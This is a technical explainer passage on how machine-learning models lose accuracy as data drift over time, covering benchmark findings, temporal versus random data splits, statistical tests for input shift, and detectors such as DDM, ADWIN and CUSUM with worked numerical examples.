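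Invariance methods such as CORAL are designed to find patterns that hold in every domain. A stream of data has no natural domains, so Yao and colleagues treated every run of L consecutive periods as a domain, which gives T − L + 1 overlapping windows for T periods. LISA, a related method, trains on blends of examples that share a label, so it needs no windows. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages a network's weights from several points in training. The table gives the scores in the test years.

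| Task | Ordinary | Fine-tuning | EWC | CORAL | LISA | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
| Readmission | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Hospital deaths | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| News headlines | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Preprint titles | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 47.8 | 44.4 |

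No method beat ordinary training on all six tasks. Fine-tuning and EWC gained more than four points on preprints, where the change is gradual and their bias towards the latest years helps. They lost about ten points on satellite images and hospital deaths. Yao and colleagues note that most continual-learning methods aim to prevent catastrophic forgetting, but the benchmark measures only accuracy on future data. Some of the differences may be noise, since each score averages three training runs. For hospital deaths, the ordinary model's score had a standard deviation of 9 points, more than CORAL's gain.

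### The shapes of decline

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's error changes with its age, the time since it was last trained. They paired four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) with 32 datasets. The models predicted the next day's temperature or humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 stocks.

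They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they picked a random date t0, trained a model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from dT days later. They then divided its mean squared error (MSE) on the later data by its error at launch:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

A ratio of 1 means no change. Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, and it took several forms:

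- **Gradual decline.** The error grows no faster than in a straight line.
- **Sudden failure.** The model stays accurate for a long time and then breaks down. A neural network predicted Basel weather well for a year before its error shot up, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data.
- **Widening spread.** The median error stays low, but the gap between the best and worst quarters of deployments grows.
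- **Clusters.** Errors bunch around a few values, and a model may jump from one to another.
- **Seasonal swings.** The error rises and falls over a year. For a neural network predicting the weather, the swings were larger after three months of training data than after a full year.

A limit on the average error would catch gradual decline but could miss a widening spread.

The 91% figure is weak evidence about deployed models in general. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or stocks, which probably resemble one another. All the tasks involve predicting a number, so the study did not test classifiers. Vela and colleagues kept only smooth datasets without abrupt changes, and only models that fitted well at launch. They do not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation. For stocks, the error ratio can rise without any loss of skill, because if a price doubles and the percentage error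 stays the same, the squared error quadruples.

A fixed model's expected error can change only if the distribution of its data changes. Vela and colleagues nonetheless conclude that ageing is separate from drift and that its causes lie in the models. Their results show that the same change in the data can make one model much less accurate and barely affect another. But their screening of the datasets for abrupt changes in the target variable would not rule out a slow change in its relation to the inputs.

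The error ratio also compares different test data, so a model looks older in a season when flights are hard to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical models, avoids this by testing an old model and a current one on the same year's patients. Its "aging effect" for a model trained Δ years earlier is the average over target years t of

(AUC_t − AUC_{t−Δ}) / (AUC_t − 0.5)

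where the subscript is the year of training. If the current model has an AUC of 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old model has lost 0.03 of a possible 0.30, or 10% of the current model's advantage over guessing.

### Models that barely aged

Some models in the study by Vela and colleagues kept nearly the same error for several years. One, which predicted patient waiting times, did so even though the data contained serious outliers and drifted downward.

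Yao and colleagues dropped a rainfall dataset from *Wild-Time* because accuracy on it fell too little over time. A model trained on data from autumn to spring was 46.1% accurate on data from May to August, compared with 47.6% for a model that had also trained on the summer months. The change of season alters temperatures and many other inputs, but it had little effect on accuracy. Models also lost little accuracy over the years on the Amazon and Yelp reviews that WILDS rejected.

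*Wild-Time* also excluded a drug-discovery dataset because the loss in accuracy came suddenly, in 2017. Predicted and measured binding strengths had a correlation of 0.36 for a model trained on data from 2013 to 2016, compared with 0.72 for one trained on all years. The benchmark therefore under-represents both harmless change and abrupt failure.

### Why a random split hides the decline

Developers often shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose spammers introduce a new template every month and use each one for five months, so that five templates each account for a fifth of the spam in any month. A filter catches every template that appeared in its training data and misses all others. Its developer has ten months of email and puts a random 80% in the training set. Even the template introduced in month 10 is in the training set, so the filter catches all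 the spam in the test set.

After launch, the filter catches 80% of spam in month 11, because one template in five is new. The rate falls to 60% in month 12, 40% in month 13, 20% in month 14 and zero in month 15. If the developer had trained the filter on months 1 to 8 and tested it on months 9 and 10, it would have caught 80% and then 60%, the same rates as in the first two months after launch.

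*SEROA* (2026) tested three published classifiers that identify online services from encrypted network traffic. All three had macro F1 scores above 90% when the data was split randomly into training and test sets, but about 75% when the test data came later than the training data.

The choice of split can also change which model looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used second-by-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. With a random split, nearly every test record comes from moments before or after a training record, so the score measures how well a model predicts fuel consumption in conditions it has already seen. When the test data came from the final 20% of the records, the ranking of the two families of models reversed. Tree ensembles then scored far worse on test data than on training data, although the two scores had been close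 with the random split.

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) found a milder effect in eight industrial datasets, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, had a smaller lead over neural networks on later data than on shuffled data. Many standard benchmarks can't be used to measure such effects because they don't record dates. Of the 100 datasets the paper examined, 53 might contain drift and had no other serious flaw, but only 15 of those record dates.

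How much a random split overstates a model's performance depends on the period. For models that predict clicks on adverts, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that a random split overstated AUC by about 0.014 at one start date and changed it by less than 0.001 at another. Even at the second date, the random split roughly halved one of the three models' apparent calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual click rates.

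Splitting data into training and test sets by date can introduce its own bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only trials that had ended. Sorting them by start date would have filled the test set with short trials, because long ones that began recently were still running. The researchers sorted them by completion date instead, which reduced the difference between training and test data.

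Holding back the newest data from training can also lower accuracy, since those data are usually the most useful. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) tested models on the *TabReD* datasets, always using later data for the test. They varied only how they split the earlier data between training and validation, the set used to choose among versions of a model. Closing the time gap between the training data and the test period improved results by 1.62% on average. Splitting the earlier data randomly improved results by 2.17% over the usual chronological split, but results varied much more between runs. Their own method, which trains on the newest data and validates on older data, improved results by 2.18% with far less variation. A random split is therefore safe for validation as long as the final test uses later data.

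### Prediction sets during COVID-19

The same event can affect similar models very differently. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping point. The models used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. The model's designer chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, here 90% of the time, and calibrates the set's size on held-out data. The method guarantees this rate if the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that the sequence in which they appear carries no information.

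Lee trained gradient-boosted trees on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from February to July, and tested them on later orders. The share of prediction sets that contained the correct label fell by 0.1 percentage points on the easiest task, by 8.5 to 18.5 points on four others, and by 71 to 77 points on the remaining three. Three standard measures of change in the inputs detected a shift in all eight tasks. Their values had almost no correlation with the size of the drop (at most 0.19), so an operator could not have used them to decide which models to fix first.

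A model's reliance on its most important feature was a better predictor of the loss. Lee measured this reliance as the top feature's share of the total SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input features. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss. In at least two of the three worst cases, the top feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test data.

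When Lee repeated the experiment on data from 2018 and 2019, the losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller. The pandemic still may not be the whole explanation, because document numbers change in any year.

The sample was only eight tasks, and Lee also found that tasks with more possible labels tended to do worse. Adding eight datasets from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85, though four of the added datasets contained no real shift. The measure also produced false positives. The task that lost only 0.1 points had a top-feature share of 43%, above Lee's 40% warning level. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43).

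### What predicts the speed of decline

In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) trained text classifiers on one year of data and tested them on every other year in three collections spanning 6 to 19 years. They balanced the labels in each year so that label shift could not affect the results. Accuracy fell less for book reviews, whose language is fairly stable, than for social media posts. The amount of vocabulary the years shared and the speed at which accuracy fell over the first few years both helped to predict the long-run decline. A developer can measure shared vocabulary without labels, before paying anyone to annotate new data.

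*No Time Like the Present* (2022) found a similar link in online comment moderation. As the gap between the training and test periods grew, their vocabularies became less similar and the classifier became less accurate. Accuracy fell much more for newer comments than for older ones, perhaps because news coverage keeps old words in use while adding new ones. It dropped sharply when COVID-19 introduced many new terms, and no extrapolation from earlier years would have predicted that drop.

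In security, attackers have a reason to make detectors obsolete. *LAMDA* (2025) and *McNdroid* (2026) report that Android malware detectors get worse as malicious and ordinary apps change. *LAMDA* includes more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, and *McNdroid* covers 12 years. *McNdroid* also reports that long-term change challenges methods meant to adapt the detectors.

How fast accuracy falls also depends on the type of model. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used three datasets: yearbook photos, Amazon reviews and preprint abstracts. For each dataset, they trained models on all data up to a given period and tested each model on every period. The models with the highest accuracy at first also declined fastest, because they relied on fine details that changed over time. Large pretrained networks with frozen weights and a small trained classifier on top declined more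 slowly, but started from a lower accuracy. Some of these networks were pretrained on large web collections that probably include photos from the later decades, so the "future" photos may not have been entirely new to them.

A model that loses accuracy faster can still be the better choice if it starts out accurate enough to remain better than the alternatives. Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the text classifier that scored best in its own year usually remained the best in later years.

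## Testing whether the inputs have changed

An operator who is still waiting for labels can check whether the inputs have changed. The usual tool is a two-sample statistical test, which compares a reference sample with a batch of recent inputs. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same input distribution, P(x).

An image has thousands of pixels, so a program first reduces each input to a few numbers. The test compares the two reduced samples and returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. That level is the false-alarm rate for a single batch, and repeating the test every day raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The reference sample should exclude the model's training data, because models tend to be more confident on that data,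 which could cause an alarm without any shift.

The reduction helps because tests get weaker as dimensions are added. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed that two popular families of tests lose power in this way even when the shifts are of comparable size. Common reductions include principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary most, and the internal features of a neural network. Any reduction discards information, so it can also hide a shift. For example, a monitor that keeps only the average brightness of each photo could miss a change in colour.

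### Comparing one dimension at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number. Let F(z) be the share of a sample at or below the value z. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares:

D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30% of reference patients have a temperature of at most 36.5 degrees and 50% of new patients do, D is at least 0.2.

After reducing the inputs to K dimensions, the monitor runs one test on each. Ten independent tests at a 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With the Bonferroni correction, the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the chosen level. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α even if the dimensions depend on one another. For ten dimensions and a 5% level, the threshold for each test is 0.5%.

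For two large samples of n points each, a single test raises an alarm when D exceeds approximately

D_crit = √(−ln(α/(2K)) / n)

The table gives this critical distance for ten dimensions. The last column shows how far the mean of a bell-shaped feature has to move to produce a gap of that size.

| Points per sample | Critical distance | Change in the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.62 |
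| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.06 |

Suppose patients' temperatures have a standard deviation of half a degree. With 100 readings per sample, the test would usually miss a thermometer that reads 0.2 degrees too high. With 10,000, it would almost always flag one that reads 0.05 degrees too high, an error that would change very few diagnoses. The result therefore depends on the sample size as well as the size of the shift. An operator with plenty of data could also require a minimum distance between the samples before raising an alarm, but would still need to find out how large a distance is harmful.

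### Comparing all dimensions together

Testing each feature separately can't detect a change in how the features relate to each other. Suppose an input has two yes-or-no features, and each is "yes" half the time. In the reference data they always agree, and in the new data they always disagree. Each feature has the same distribution as before, so separate tests would miss the change no matter how many rows were available.

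Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the joint distributions. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference in means that any function f in a certain class can produce:

MMD(P,Q) = sup_f (E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(Y)])

A kernel k determines the class of functions. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and a common choice is k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined data. With m reference inputs x and n new inputs x′, the estimate is

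MMD² = (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i,x_j) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i,x′_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i,x′_j)

The first term is the average similarity between two reference inputs, and the second is the same average for two new inputs. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference input and a new one. If nothing has changed, the terms cancel on average. In the example with two features, coded as 0 and 1, and σ = 1, the average similarity is about 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is about 0.40.

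To get a p-value, a program shuffles the combined data, divides it into two new samples and recalculates MMD², repeating the process hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an MMD² at least as large as the original. The calculation compares every pair of inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size.

With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But according to *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), simple kernels often give very similar values for different distributions of complex data such as images. The paper trains a neural network to provide a better kernel.

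### Counting categories and training a domain classifier

The chi-squared test suits categories, such as a model's predicted labels. It compares each observed count O with the count E expected if both samples had the same proportions:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Suppose a spam filter flagged 100 of 1,000 reference emails and 130 of 1,000 new ones. If the underlying proportions were equal, we would expect 115 flagged and 885 unflagged emails in each sample. Comparing these counts with the observed ones gives X² = 4.4. With two categories, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. With C categories, the threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

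Another approach is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains that the classifier's accuracy on held-out data should stay close to chance if the two distributions are the same. Rabanser and colleagues trained the classifier on half of each sample and tested it on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, chance accuracy is 50%, and a binomial test checks whether the measured accuracy is significantly different. At a 5% significance level, 61 correct answers out of 100 would raise an alarm, and so would 51% accuracy on 10,000 inputs. The inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new can also show the operator what has changed.

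### Testing the model's own outputs

The deployed model already reduces each input to a few numbers, the probabilities it gives to the classes. Black-box shift detection runs a two-sample test on these outputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the method with the example of a pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays in August. About 0.1% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the distribution of its inputs must have changed.

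The method has a firm justification under label shift, where P(x|y) stays the same. A fixed model then also makes the same mistakes at the same rates within each class. Write ŷ for the predicted label and Q for the deployment distribution. The share of each prediction in deployment is

Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ|y) Q(y)

Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are ill, it flags 17% of all patients. If 20% are ill, it flags 24%. Each rate of illness gives a different rate of flags, so a change in one means a change in the other. Comparing rates of flags can therefore detect a change in the rate of illness even if the model is inaccurate, unless it flags ill and healthy patients equally often.

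For several classes, Lipton and colleagues require an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often each prediction occurs with each true label. Invertibility ensures that different mixes of true labels produce different mixes of predictions. The training data must also include every class that appears in deployment.

Without label shift, a change in outputs still means the inputs have changed, but the inputs can change without affecting the outputs. The cause of a change in outputs is also less clear. If a new scanner makes the model in the example flag 24% of patients instead of 17%, the formula would wrongly double the estimated rate of illness.

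Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from the reference data. When they removed half of the fives, testing the outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images and nearly as much as a test on the true labels, which an operator would not have.

### Simulated shifts on digits and photos

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether testing outputs also works for other kinds of shift. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The changes included adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing one class, and making adversarial edits, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected. The table shows the percentage of shifts each method detected at a 5% significance level, for different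 numbers of new images.

| What the test compares | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Principal components | KS | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Class probabilities (softmax outputs) | KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted class | chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier's guesses | binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
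| Features from an untrained network | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |

Testing the class probabilities worked best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Reducing them to a single predicted class lost useful information about confidence. The domain classifier did poorly with fewer than 100 images, probably because it had to train on half of them. Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues given how strict the Bonferroni correction is. They did not run MMD on 10,000 images because of the computation required.

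Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated the experiment for three of the combinations with their own code. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

The 79% figure depends heavily on which shifts were tested. With 10,000 images, the tests on class probabilities detected every case of strong rotation and zoom, but only 10% of cases with the weakest noise. Removing zeros is a pure label shift, for which the method has a theoretical guarantee, yet the detection rate was 7% with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The guarantee applies to the underlying distributions, and a small sample may not reveal a difference between them.

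### Harmless shifts and a check for harm

The tests also found a shift that Rabanser and colleagues had not created, between MNIST's original training and test sets, which are supposed to have the same distribution. Many of the images that the domain classifier found most unusual were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to see and did not appear to harm the classifier.

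The change was more obvious in COIL-100, a collection of photos of 100 objects. The reference photos showed the objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new photos showed them from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling a few of the new inputs. A person labels the inputs that the domain classifier scores as most likely to be new. If the deployed model is much less accurate on these than on the reference data, the operator treats the shift as harmful. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough for a good estimate of accuracy on the new data.

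This heuristic can exaggerate the harm when a shift affects few inputs. Suppose dirt on a lens spoils 1% of photos, and the model's accuracy on those falls from 90% to 20%. Labelling the most unusual photos would suggest an accuracy of 20%, but overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.7 points. The heuristic can also miss harm from a pure concept shift, which gives the domain classifier no basis for ranking the inputs. Labelling a random sample of new inputs avoids both problems, although it takes more labels to find a rare fault.

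### Single odd inputs and whole batches

Out-of-distribution detection judges each input separately. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a hypothesis test on a single input. The detector calculates a score, such as the model's highest class probability, and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. This can be used to reject a photo of a cat sent to a model that diagnoses skin cancer, which a batch test would probably miss among a thousand ordinary photos.

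Other shifts contain no unusual inputs. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give the example of an eye-screening model validated on a diverse population and then used mostly on one ethnic group. Every new image resembles some of the reference images, and only the proportions have changed. An outlier detector is therefore unsuitable, but a batch test can detect the shift.

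In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one collection of aerial images and used it on another with matching classes. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They also tested six scores, each computed from a single image, for telling the two collections apart, and the AUCs were only 0.71 to 0.77. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the images from the new collection, the scores also flagged 83% to 88% of the images from the original one.

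Batch tests generally detected the change more often as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16. It resembles the KS test but adds up the squared gaps between the two samples instead of using only the largest gap. These rates count only batches from the new collection, so they do not measure how often the tests raise false alarms.

A score that works poorly on single images can work well on batches because averaging reduces noise. If the scores for old and new images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Averaging 64 images cuts the noise to an eighth, so the gap becomes nearly eight times as large as the remaining noise. Batch tests are slower, however, because a drone has to collect the whole batch first, whereas it can score a single image in a few thousandths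 of a second or less.

### Tests on medical images

Koch and colleagues compared three methods on 130,486 images of the retina. They simulated changes in image quality, other eye diseases, ethnicity and sex. The domain classifier performed best overall. After training on 1,000 images from each distribution, it detected a shift in image quality 14% of the time with 10 test images, 81% with 100 and every time with 500. Rabanser and colleagues had found that the classifier did poorly with small samples, but Koch and colleagues gave it a separate and larger training set.

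A shift in patients' sex was the hardest to detect. Only the domain classifier detected it, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. Missing this shift would have done little harm, since the diagnostic model graded 88% of women's images correctly and 85% of men's. Ethnicity mattered more, since the share of serious cases the model found ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, although some groups were small. Shifts towards ethnic groups that were rare in the reference data were easy to detect, but a shift towards the largest group was much harder to detect.

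*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares KS tests on a model's outputs with MMD on features from several neural networks, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. The output tests were best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. On batches of 250 mammogram exams, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD detected at least 80% with features from any of the trained networks.

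Rabanser and colleagues mostly damaged images in ways that would affect a classifier's outputs, which may be why output tests did so well in their study. A change in the share of women among patients can leave the outputs almost unchanged. A shift like this is less likely to be harmful, but it can still reduce accuracy, because false positives and false negatives can both rise while the model flags the same number of patients.

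The choice of features also matters. A network trained to diagnose disease may discard details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as signs of a patient's sex. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results from networks trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photos. They also combined the output and feature tests, using a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

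Roschewitz and colleagues also built a procedure to identify the kind of shift. It estimates the new share of each label from the model's outputs, resamples the reference data to match, and runs the feature test again. If the difference disappears, the procedure classifies the shift as a change in label proportions alone. If a difference remains, the images have changed, and a second test of the outputs checks whether the label proportions have changed too. With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of pure label shifts and 85% of cases where both the images and the label proportions had changed. A change in proportions may require only a new cut-off, whereas a new scanner may require changes to the images or the model.

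### A sales table with 137 million rows

Pullu and colleagues tested detection methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They added an artificial label to each row and changed how it depended on the inputs partway through the table. This was a pure concept shift, meaning the distribution of the inputs stayed the same, so each test included the label column as well as the inputs. In a running system, the model's predictions could replace the labels.

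Pullu and colleagues divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference sample. Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on each column raised an alarm for every block, including those before the change. The cause was two columns of identifiers, one of which had 5.9 million different values. Their KS distance from the reference was about 0.20 in every block, compared with about 0.06 for the label column after the change. With 10,000 reference rows and 20,000 rows from each block, the test raises an alarm when the distance exceeds about 0.02. They suggest removing identifier columns or sampling the reference and the blocks in the same way, but did not test either remedy.

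Ordinary MMD also flagged 98% of the unaffected blocks. When the change was strong, a faster approximation of MMD, with a threshold based on blocks from before the change, flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the others. The 3.2% is slightly optimistic because some of the same blocks had been used to set the threshold. When the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the method flagged none of the affected blocks. All the tests reacted to one block before the change. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to daytime traffic patterns, a real shift but not one they wanted to detect.

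### The same shift with different effects

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied a model that matches images with text descriptions to the tumour slides of Camelyon17. Four measures of input shift showed large changes at both unfamiliar hospitals. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other, even though one measure of shift was twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose. The model trained by Koh and colleagues lost 23 points of accuracy at that same hospital.

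## Tracking a model's errors as true labels arrive

Guan and Zhou could tell that their model got worse at one hospital and slightly better at the other only because they had labelled slides from both. An operator who receives correct answers can monitor the errors directly. The monitor records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, and raises an alarm when the 1s become too common. Unlike a test on the inputs, it can detect a pure concept shift, and it can avoid raising an alarm when the inputs change but the model remains accurate.

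### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) dates from 2004 and works like a factory control chart. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the share p_i of wrong answers among the first i predictions. Its standard deviation is

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

The method records the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when

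p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and raises an alarm when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

After a warning, the program starts storing new examples. If an alarm follows, it trains a new model on the stored examples alone. If the error rate falls back, it treats the warning as false.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 predictions, and the sum of its error rate p and standard deviation s is at its lowest. Here s is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the alarm level is about 12.85%. The model then starts getting 16% of new predictions wrong. After 200 new labels, p + s reaches the warning level. After 500 new labels, the model has made 180 errors in 1,500 predictions, so p is 12%, s is 0.84 points, and their sum is 12.84%, just below the alarm level.

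The Drift Detection Method (DDM) takes longer to raise an alarm the longer a model has run well, because it averages all errors since the last drift (*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, 2019). After 10,000 predictions at a 10% error rate, it takes about 1,130 labels to detect a rise to 16%, and after 100,000 predictions it takes about 3,300.

DDM can also raise false alarms early on. A model with a 1% error rate has a 74% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 predictions. In that case p_min and s_min are both zero, and a single mistake triggers an alarm.

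Gama and colleagues tested DDM on Australian electricity prices, using it to choose how much past data to train a decision tree on. The tree's error rate on the final day was 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. A search through more than a hundred possible starting weeks for the training data, which used the test labels and so would be impossible in practice, found no lower error rate. DDM never raised an alarm on census records collected at one point in time, which should contain no drift.

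### ADWIN and CUSUM

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, forgets old data when they no longer match new data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how fast their data would change. The program keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ entries and a newer part with n₁. If the two average error rates differ by at least ε_cut, it signals a change and drops the older part:

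ε_cut = √((1/(2m)) ln(4n/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

The parameter δ limits how often the program cuts the window by mistake. While nothing changes, the window grows and smaller differences become detectable.

In the example above, with 1,000 old labels, 500 new ones and δ = 5%, the error rates of the two parts would have to differ by 13 percentage points for ADWIN to react. They differ by only 6. A jump from 10% to 30% would trigger a cut after about 170 labels. The formula is conservative because it holds for any values between 0 and 1, and common implementations use a tighter version that accounts for the variance. ADWIN also reacts when errors become rarer, so an operator who cares only about rising errors has to check the direction of the change.

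CUSUM (cumulative sum) comes from industrial quality control. It adds up how far each observation exceeds its expected value and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. If μ₀ is the normal error rate, x_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and k is a small allowance, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Take a normal error rate of 10% and an allowance of 3 points. Each error adds 0.87 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.13. At the normal rate the sum tends to drift down and stay near zero. At 16% it climbs by 0.03 per prediction on average.

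CUSUM runs indefinitely, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. Users choose its threshold by the average time until that happens, called the average run length. In this example, a threshold of 10 gives roughly 20,000 predictions between false alarms and detects the rise to 16% after about 280 labels. A threshold of 15 gives nearly 400,000 predictions between false alarms and detects the rise after about 440 labels. The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. A long run of good results doesn't delay later detection, because the sum can't fall below zero. The operator needs to know the normal error rate to use CUSUM, and the best allowance depends on the size of the rise the operator wants to catch.

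### How the detectors fare in benchmarks

Most benchmarks of these detectors use a model that keeps learning as labels arrive. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* how much the results depend on that model. They ran three detectors on one simulated stream with gradual drift, using three learners: naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces outdated branches.

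| Learner | Detector | Predictions between false alarms | Detection delay | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
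| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

DDM went about 170 times as long between false alarms with naive Bayes as with a Hoeffding tree. A common summary score divides the time between false alarms by the detection delay and multiplies the result by the share of drifts detected. DDM had the best score of any detector for naive Bayes even though it missed 70% of the drifts, because the score favors detectors that rarely raise an alarm.

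Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors, all at their default settings, on 16 datasets. They used a simple learner that predicts the most common label among similar recent inputs. Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift, because the error rate never jumps when drift is gradual.

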